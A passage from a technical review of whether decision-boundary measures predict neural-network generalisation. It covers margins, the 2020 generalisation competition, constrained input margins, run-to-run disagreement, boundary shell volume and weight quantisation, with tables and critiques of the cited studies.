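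The researchers measured margins at four layers of each network, the pixels and three hidden layers. At each layer they made the first-order estimate of the l2 distance to the boundary for every correctly classified training image. They divided these distances by the square root of the total variance of the layer's activations. Five numbers then summarised each layer: the median, the two quartiles, and a lower and an upper limit that exclude outliers. This gave 20 numbers θᵢ per network, and a linear regression found the coefficients in

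predicted gap = b + a₁ ln θ₁ + … + a₂₀ ln θ₂₀.

The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains, reduced to account for the number of coefficients.

| Margins used | Nine-layer, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input margins only | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Best single hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| All four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
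| All four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Output margins divided by the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues reached 0.73 on the nine-layer networks. With all four layers, the formula explained 90%, 81% and 96% of the variation among networks left out of the fit. This test may have been easy, though, because the researchers trained each configuration two or three times. Unless they kept these copies on the same side of the split, most left-out networks shared a configuration with a network used in the fit.

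The regression's coefficients can have either sign, so it also does not show that wider margins go with smaller gaps. For the second hidden layer of the nine-layer networks, the coefficient was 1.40 for the median and −3.79 for the upper quartile. Individual signs are hard to interpret because these statistics are closely related. In one comparison, a network with 85% test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins than one with 55%, but slightly smaller input margins.

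### Ruling out hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as network depth or learning rate. If deeper networks had both larger margins and smaller gaps, margins would appear to predict generalisation even if they had no influence on it. Several of the same researchers later criticised the 2018 study for not varying depth within a group, comparing networks with very different training errors, and having to learn its coefficients from the networks themselves.

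*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) made a larger comparison, covering more than 40 measures. The main set had 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Repeated runs and a set for SVHN brought the total above 10,000 networks.

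The margin measure in this comparison was the output margin that 90% of the training images exceed. Larger output margins were only weakly associated with smaller generalisation gaps (Kendall's τ = 0.12). A measure that reflected depth and was otherwise random would have reached 0.36. Between networks that differed only in depth, τ was 0.76, but between networks that differed only in dropout it was −0.59, meaning that larger margins came with larger gaps. Stopping training at the same loss for every network probably weakened the measure, because it leaves output margins little room to vary.

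A spectral measure similar to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues had a τ of −0.54, so networks that scored as more complex tended to generalise better. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error, and the best had a τ of 0.48.

An average over many networks can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from this comparison in many separate settings. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

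### The conditional mutual information score

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to submit programs that take a trained network and its training data and return a number. That number should be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers judged the programs by conditional mutual information, which is designed to discount measures that merely reflect a hyperparameter. The calculation has four steps:

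1. Choose some hyperparameters and sort the networks into groups that share their values. Two learning rates and two depths give four groups.
2. For every pair of networks within a group, note which has the larger measure and which has the larger gap.
3. Calculate how much the order by measure reveals about the order by gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average this over the groups.
4. Repeat with other choices of hyperparameters and keep the lowest result.

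If a measure orders a share q of the pairs in a group correctly, and there are no ties, the value for that group is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is 0 for q = 50%, 0.19 for 75%, 0.53 for 90% and 1 for 100%. It is also 1 for q = 0%, because a measure that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

Suppose four networks have two layers, four have six, and a measure reflects only depth. It correctly orders all 16 pairs of networks with different depths, but only 6 of the 12 pairs with the same depth, three in each group. Overall it is right for 22 of 28 pairs, which gives a τ of 0.57 and a value of 0.25. Within each depth group it is right for exactly half of the pairs, so the value falls to 0. The final score is the lowest value, which here is 0.

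Output margins scored only 0.005 in the 2019 comparison, equivalent to ordering about 54% of the pairs correctly. The true generalisation gap scored 0.050 with random errors of about five percentage points added. The organisers could use the score to rule out only the hyperparameters they had recorded, and in practice they often limited how many they combined. Jiang and colleagues (2019) called their related controls only a small step towards establishing causes.

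The competition used 550 networks in eight tasks, each with its own combination of architecture and dataset. All the networks had a training loss close to zero. Natekar and Sharma won with a measure that combined how well the classes cluster in the hidden layers with accuracy on blends of training images. The measure averaged 22.9 out of 100 on the four final tasks. They also tried measuring hidden-layer margins on blended images, and this measure averaged 13.9.

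### Input margins in a few directions

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) argued in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that the nearest part of the boundary often lies in a direction that hardly matters for new images. For example, the border pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so a boundary that can be reached only by brightening them does not affect how real digits are classified. The researchers therefore measured distances only along the directions in which the training images vary most.

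Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. With the first m components as the rows of a matrix P, the first-order estimate of the l2 distance to the boundary with class j becomes

(z_c − z_j) / ‖P(∇z_c − ∇z_j)‖.

Tilting the boundary in the earlier example reduced the l2 input margin of the point (1, 0) from 1 to 0.05 with almost no loss of accuracy. The point's distance to the boundary along x₁, the direction in which the data vary most, stayed at 1.

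The full method is a version of DeepFool that starts from a correctly classified training image. At each step, it projects the gradient of each logit gap onto the chosen components, picks the nearest class, takes a quarter of the DeepFool step, and clips the pixels to the range of values in the dataset. It stops when the distance almost stops changing or the gap between the top two logits stops shrinking, usually after 2 to 10 steps. The constrained margin is the average distance over 5,000 training images, or over all of them in smaller datasets. An automatic rule that used no class labels set the number of components, from three to eight, by finding where the variance per component levels off.

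The table shows Mouton and colleagues' results on the competition's networks. The margin columns give Kendall's τ between the average margin and test accuracy. Because these networks all fit their training data, test accuracy ranks them almost the same way as the generalisation gap does. The last column gives the constrained margin's conditional mutual information score, out of 100. The competition had no Task 3.

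| Task and dataset | Constrained input margin | Ordinary input margin | Hidden-layer margin, first layer | Hidden-layer margin, all layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 39.5 |
| 2, SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 52.0 |
| 4, CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 21.4 |
| 5, CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 4.9 |
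| 6, Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 30.8 |
| 7, Oxford Pets | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 13.3 |
| 8, Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 13.5 |
| 9, CIFAR-10 with altered copies of images | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 51.5 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 28.4 |

The constrained margin averaged 27.3 on the four final tasks (6 to 9), compared with 22.9 for the winning entry and 24.2 for the best later method in the comparison. The researchers developed the constrained margin after the competition, when all the networks were public, but report that they did not tune it on the final tasks.

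Ordinary input margins predict generalisation poorly even when they are measured more accurately. The figures in the table use the first-order estimate. When Mouton and colleagues replaced it with DeepFool, which finds actual boundary points, the average τ fell from 0.24 to 0.09 for ordinary input margins and rose from 0.58 to 0.66 for constrained margins. The directions along which margins were measured mattered much more than the estimation method. In Tasks 1 and 6, margins along the first ten components predicted accuracy well, but the correlation gradually weakened and became negative for later components.

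Mouton and colleagues tested whether larger input margins mean better generalisation more strictly than the 2018 study, whose results seem to conflict with theirs. In the 2018 study, input margins alone explained 77% of the variation among nine-layer CIFAR-10 networks, but the regression fitted five coefficients, each of which could be positive or negative, and the networks differed in training error and in the number of wrong labels. Mouton and colleagues used a single average margin, with larger values always predicting better generalisation, on networks that had all fitted correctly labelled data.

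The constrained margin has weaknesses too. In Task 1, margin was clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups, so the margin compares networks of different depths less well. No single hyperparameter explained the weak results in Tasks 5 and 7. The directions of greatest variance might also be the wrong ones to use for some datasets, since a class can depend on a faint detail. None of the experiments tested whether enlarging the constrained margin during training improves accuracy, so they do not show that a large margin causes good generalisation.

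### Mislabelled images and noise

An average margin depends on the training images as well as on the network. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, trained multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They gave wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. In separate runs, they kept the labels but replaced the same share of images with random noise. They then used a slow but precise search to measure the l2 input margins of 10,000 training images per network.

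Mislabelled images and noise images both had much smaller margins than clean ones. Wrong labels also reduced the margins of the clean images and lowered accuracy on new data, while noise images hardly affected either. Suppose clean images have an input margin of 1 and noise images 0.2. If a tenth of the training set is noise, the average margin drops to 0.92, although the network may be just as accurate on new images.

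Theunissen and colleagues suggest two causes. A mislabelled image of a 7 lies among correctly labelled 7s, so the boundary has to pass between them. A noise image is far from everything else, so training need not move the boundary much further from it. They conclude that average margins can be compared only between networks whose training sets contain similar proportions of mislabelled and noise images.

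In these experiments, average input margins and accuracy both increased with network width. But only the width changed within each set of networks, and the competition's score was designed to discount this kind of correlation. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) found that normalised output margins predicted the test error of 100 convolutional networks, but it has the same limitation, because those networks differed only in the size of their starting weights.

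### Breiman's dilemma

Larger margins can also come with worse generalisation. In 1999 Leo Breiman designed a boosting algorithm, which combines many simple classifiers through a weighted vote. It gave larger voting margins across the training set than AdaBoost, the standard boosting method, but had a higher test error. He concluded that trying too hard to enlarge margins leads to overfitting.

Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, found the same problem in convolutional networks. They tracked output margins, divided by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, during training on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted. In a network with 92,610 weights, the test error began to rise after about ten epochs. At about the same time, the large margins began to shrink while the small ones kept growing, so the overfitting could be detected from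 the training images alone. A wider network with 5.8 million weights overfitted similarly, but all of its margins kept growing, so they could not be used to detect the overfitting.

Their explanation starts from a bound on the test error that has the same form as Bartlett and colleagues' bound. It adds the share of training images with a margin below γ to a complexity term, here C/γ. C measures how well networks of the given architecture, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, can fit random labels. If C is modest, the share of images with small margins can track the test error. A network with limited capacity must eventually reduce some of its large margins to correct difficult images, and the share reflects this trade-off. A very flexible network can enlarge every margin at once, even while it memorises wrong labels. C is then so large that the bound barely constrains the test error.

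This suggests checking how margins change during training. If large margins start to shrink while small ones grow, the margins probably contain information about the test error. If all of them grow together, they may not. The number of weights alone does not determine which happens. For the network with 5.8 million weights, margins contained this information on the harder CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, they contained it on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-100.

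The check also depends on how one estimates the Lipschitz constant, so it is not a sharp test. Zhu and colleagues compared a crude estimate of 10¹⁷ or more with a tighter one of about 1,000. With the tighter estimate, the margins stayed informative for somewhat larger networks, but they still stopped being informative as the networks grew further. These experiments follow one network through training rather than rank finished networks.

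### Larger networks and newer tests

Recent work gives further reasons to distrust measures that combine output margins with weight size. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and calculated the ratio of its path norm to an output margin. The path norm combines the weights along every path from input to output. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate barely affected the test error but completely changed this ratio. After the network fitted its training data, the ratio fell under stochastic gradient descent with momentum and rose under Adam. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate reversed how the ratio responded to wrong labels.

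Different optimisers favour different margins, so a good measure should arguably depend on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis accept this where the optimiser changes the network's predictions, but object to large swings in a measure when accuracy stays almost the same. They recommend measures that do not change when someone rescales the layers without altering the predictions. Constrained input margins meet this condition because they depend only on where the boundary lies, but Zhang and Louis did not include them in their main experiments.

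Evidence from large models mostly concerns measures other than margins. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) tested pre-trained vision models on ImageNet and found better test performance where the final layer's activations had fewer effective dimensions, but it did not test margins. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) measured hidden-layer margins in networks that detect forged photographs. Across 20 kinds of image processing, margins at the first and last layers correlated with the generalisation gap, but margins at the layers between did not. That gap includes the effect of a change in image type, so it differs from the gap that the competition's entrants tried to predict.

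## Does a simpler or more reproducible boundary mean better generalisation?

Networks whose boundaries come out nearly the same in every training run tend to be more accurate on new images. Much of this link is nearly automatic, because when two runs predict different classes for an image, at least one must be wrong. The evidence that simpler boundaries generalise better is weaker. In convolutional networks, the relationship depends on where one measures the boundary, and multilayer perceptrons show no stable pattern.

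### Class regions on a plane through three images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, drew class regions on planes, each through three CIFAR-10 images, and coloured each point by the class the network predicts there.

The decision regions were large and featureless on planes through random noise or through photographs with shuffled pixels. One convolutional network classified almost all such noise as "bird". Somepalli and colleagues proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough gives nearly the same output for almost every image of random pixels. Training shapes the boundary mainly near real images, so we learn little from planes through noise about how a network classifies photographs.

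The study compared pairs of networks by calculating the share of points at which both predict the same class, using 500 planes in input space with 2,500 points each. Networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights had similar decision regions. Convolutional networks also resembled one another, with or without skip connections. A multilayer perceptron with five hidden layers, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (which applies small perceptrons to patches of the image) all differed from the convolutional networks and from each other. On a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

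The perceptron's class regions were the most complex and fragmented. In the SplineCam comparison on MNIST, a convolutional network had far more linear regions than a perceptron. The two findings are compatible because the predicted class stays the same across most borders between linear regions. A convolutional network's shared weights restrict the boundaries it can form and may make them simpler, but Somepalli and colleagues did not test that explanation.

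The table shows how often two runs agreed and how accurate the networks were under three training methods. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) modifies SGD to look for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Architecture | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SAM | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
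| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 93.0% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 70.9% | 75.5% | 74.7% |

For ResNet-18, agreement between runs and accuracy rise together, but across architectures, higher agreement can accompany lower accuracy. With SGD, the transformer's runs agreed more often than the Mixer's, but the transformer was less accurate. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that different architectures reach low test error by different strategies. But their transformer was 20 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-18, so some of the difference between the two models' decision regions may reflect the transformer's mistakes.

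Wider convolutional networks were more reproducible, and the widest network in the study had the highest agreement. Training one network to copy another's outputs nearly always made its decision regions more like the other network's.

### Fragmented regions and double descent

Classical theory predicts that test error first falls and then rises as a model grows, because small models cannot fit the data and large ones overfit. In double descent, the error falls a second time as the model grows further. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training labels.

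A linear example shows why a model of this size can be unstable. Suppose a model predicts wx from a single number x and is trained on one example with label y. To fit the label exactly, w must equal y/x. If x = 0.1, an error of 1 in the label changes w by 10, which greatly alters the predictions for other values of x. If the model has a second input, so that the example is (0.1, 1), many pairs of weights fit the label, and the same error moves the pair with the smallest norm by a distance of only about 1. Gradient descent on a squared loss, starting from zero, finds this pair.

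Somepalli and colleagues looked for such instability in ResNet-18 by varying its width k, which sets the number of filters in its convolutional layers and is normally 64. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. Test error had a minimum at k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10 and then fell again.

They counted the connected class regions on each plane and averaged the counts over 1,000 planes. The average peaked sharply near k = 10, where agreement between runs also dropped, so the extra regions were largely specific to each run. Agreement also dropped when they varied the random sampling of the data instead of the starting weights. With correct labels, the count had a smaller peak around k = 7 and agreement dipped less, but these effects were too weak to produce double descent.

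Wrong labels could raise the test error in two ways. The network has to put each mislabelled image in a region of the wrong class, and that region may also contain new images. The boundary may also break into fragments that no training label requires. To find out which matters more, Somepalli and colleagues measured the average distance from an image to the edge of its class region in ten random directions, which is different from the input margin. As the width increased beyond k = 10, this distance grew even for mislabelled images, which suggests that the regions around them were growing. The test error still fell, so Somepalli and colleagues attribute its peak to the unnecessary fragments.

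This argument has a gap, because moving an image in a random direction adds noise to it, so a region can grow in such directions without containing more photographs. The comparison with linear models is also imperfect. In simple linear models the test error peaks where the training error reaches zero, but Somepalli and colleagues report that at k = 10 the network had not yet fitted some of the mislabelled images.

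Fragments that look separate on a plane may also belong to one region that connects outside the plane. This is plausible because Swaminathan and Akgün could fill every loop they tested in standard ImageNet networks without leaving the class, but they did not test networks near the interpolation threshold.

They also compared trained and untrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. With the same computing budget, they could fill all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They first had to adjust the random networks' logits, because otherwise those networks predicted one class for almost every image. Training seems to make class regions simpler by this measure. But the effort needed to fill a loop did not fall steadily between epochs 1 and 30, so there is little evidence here that continuing simplification drives the improvement in accuracy.

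### Variability between training runs

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define a boundary's "algorithm variability" as the probability that two networks whose training runs differ only in their random seeds disagree on a new image. To estimate this, they used an image generator to make 100,000 artificial images for each dataset.

They trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten runs for each setting. Networks with lower variability had higher test accuracy. Variability and test error also fell together during training and as the training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 images. When 20% of the labels were wrong, both measures fell, rose and fell again during training.

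In another experiment, Lei and colleagues ranked 50 convolutional and residual networks of different widths and depths. The rank correlation between variability and test accuracy had a magnitude above 0.9. They describe this correlation as positive in the text, but report a negative one in the abstract and the other experiments, so the sign is probably a mistake. Variability ranked the networks better than marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian score for choosing between models. Neither method needs labelled test images.

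A boundary can also become simpler but less reproducible. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, but Lei and colleagues found that it also makes the boundary more variable and lowers test accuracy. A flat boundary is therefore a poor sign of good generalisation. Lei and colleagues argue that a strongly curved boundary may result from a difficult task rather than cause errors.

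### Why disagreement follows the test error

Lei and colleagues proved that high variability implies a high test error. Let V be the variability and e the average error rate over training runs. Two runs can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong. The probability of this is 2e minus the probability that both are wrong, which is at least e². So V is at most 2e − e², and rearranging gives

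e ≥ 1 − √(1 − V).

If two runs disagree on 10% of new images, the average error is at least 5.1%. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, however, because networks that all make the same mistakes never disagree.

In practice, the test error is often close to V itself. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When the two networks shared their training data and differed only in their starting weights or the order of the images, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Kendall's τ between the two quantities was generally above 0.85, but fell to about 0.6 among only networks trained with altered copies of images, or among only networks trained without them.

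Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by calibration. A collection of runs is calibrated if its votes match the true frequencies of the classes. For example, if 70% of runs label each image in some group "cat" and 30% label it "dog", calibration requires 70% of these images to be cats and 30% dogs.

- A random run says "cat" with probability 0.7 and is then wrong 30% of the time. It says "dog" with probability 0.3 and is then wrong 70% of the time. Its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
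- Two random runs disagree if one says "cat" and the other "dog", which also has a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration makes the average disagreement equal to the average test error, but not that trained networks are calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, and the method was attractive mainly because it didn't need them.

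Given these results, the correlation that Lei and colleagues found is much less surprising. Variability is useful for estimating a network's error, but it does not explain why one network makes fewer errors than another.

### Rebuilding the boundary from part of the data

Lei and colleagues' second measure, "data variability", compares networks trained on all the data with networks trained on a fraction η of it. The reconstruction error ε is the probability that the two kinds of network disagree on a new image, for the best possible subset of that size. If a small subset reproduces the boundary, its images act like support vectors. At η = 1 the measure reduces to algorithm variability.

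No one can search all possible subsets, so Lei and colleagues used an existing method that ranks training images by importance. They trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The larger the training set, the more closely a given fraction of it reproduced the boundary.

They also derived an upper bound on the test error. For m training images, it holds with a probability of about 1 − δ:

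test error ≤ Ω + √(4ΩΔ) + 8Δ + ε,

where

Ω = ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − η)m)) and Δ = η ln(e/η) + ln(2/δ)/m.

In Δ, e is the base of natural logarithms. Unlike the spectral bounds, this bound does not use the weights, so network size does not directly affect it. But it is vacuous unless the subset is tiny. The smallest subsets in the experiments contained 10% of the data, and for these the term 8Δ alone is about 2.6. This term drops below 1 only if η is below about 2.7%, or 1,350 images for the full CIFAR-10 training set. For the bound to be useful, networks trained on so few images would also have to agree closely with networks trained on all 50,000.

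The proof also assumes that, for every image left out of the subset, the most common prediction among networks trained on the subset is the correct class. This is a strong assumption because it includes much of the generalisation that the bound is meant to explain.

### The volume of a thin shell

Another measure of simplicity is the boundary's size. In a square with sides of length 1, a straight boundary across the middle has a length of 1, while a winding one might have a length of 3. The strip of points within 0.01 of the boundary has an area of about 0.02 for the straight boundary and 0.06 for the winding one. In more dimensions, the points within a small distance ε of the boundary form a thin shell whose volume is about 2ε times the boundary's surface area, so comparing shell volumes amounts to comparing surface areas.

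Burfitt and colleagues estimated this volume by choosing 100,000 random points in a region and attacking each with the fast gradient sign method at a small size ε. The share of points whose class changed estimates the share of the region that the shell fills. If the true share is 10%, the typical sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points, regardless of how many pixels the images have. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

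They measured two regions in detail. The first is a set of cubes around the training images, in which each pixel can vary by up to 0.2, or 0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Random points in these cubes are noisy versions of the images. The second is a set of similar cubes around boundary points, which they found on straight lines between training images of different classes.

The experiments varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5, with ten networks for each rate. The table summarises the results.

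| Network and data | Dropout rate with best accuracy | Volume near training images | Volume between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | Highest rates tested | Falls throughout | Rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | Lowest at 0.3 | Mostly rises |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 to 0.4 | Lowest around 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Levels off from 0.3 | Lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly, with much noise |
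| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Falls |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Rises |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Where the volume between classes peaks | Falls throughout | Rises, then falls |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | Repeatedly rises and falls | Dips near the same three rates |

In convolutional networks, boundary volume near the training images was smallest at or just below the best dropout rate. Between the classes, the volume tended to increase with dropout, including over the range where accuracy was improving. The abstract therefore simplifies the results when it describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in these networks.

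The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern, and even changing the optimiser on MNIST reversed the trend between the classes. Burfitt and colleagues point out that the best accuracy still coincided with a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is weak evidence, because the turning point could be a minimum or a maximum in either volume.

Even the convolutional results are hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, dropout was the only setting varied within each comparison, but the convolutional networks with more dropout also trained for more epochs, so longer training may have contributed to the changes in volume. Second, the attack measures l-infinity distance, but the link between shell volume and surface area requires l2 distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the two distances differ by an almost constant factor for a randomly oriented boundary. A trained boundary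 is not randomly oriented, so dropout could change this factor as well as the surface area.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation rounds a network's weights to a small set of values so that the network needs less memory and energy. With 8 bits each weight can take 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16. The rounded network starts as a copy of the original, so comparing the two shows how far a boundary can move without much effect on accuracy.

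Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, divided a two-dimensional slice of the input space into small cells and marked those the boundary passes through. He compared two networks' boundaries by their Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all marked cells that are marked for only one of the two networks.

For a small perceptron trained on handwritten digits, rounding to 8 bits did not change the predicted class of any test image, but the Jaccard distance between the old and new boundaries on the slice was 0.43. At 4 bits the distance was 0.97, although accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.3%. These distances overstate the change, because a boundary one cell wide that moves sideways by one cell may have no cells in common with the old one, which gives a distance of 1. Only 0.6% of the points on the slice changed class at 8 bits, and 9.5% at 4 bits. By a first-order estimate, the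 4-bit boundary moved by a median l2 distance of 0.029, while 90% of the images had estimated l2 input margins above 0.18.

The changes mostly affected images with small output margins, measured here as the gap between the top two logits. In a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10, rounding to 6 bits changed 3.4% of predictions on new images. Almost all of these changes were among the fifth of images with the smallest gaps, where 16.9% of predictions changed. In a residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10, rounding to 6 bits changed 5.3% of predictions but lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, because newly correct and newly wrong predictions largely cancelled out.

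Kiselev also trained networks further with simulated rounding, which can preserve or improve accuracy. The 4-bit version chosen for its accuracy classified 16.7% of new images differently from the original network. A network can therefore keep its accuracy while its boundary changes.

Rounding still seems to move the boundary less than retraining does. The residual network was 70% accurate, so if the relationship that Jiang and colleagues found holds here too, two separate training runs would disagree on roughly 23% to 30% of new images, compared with the 5.3% changed by rounding to 6 bits.
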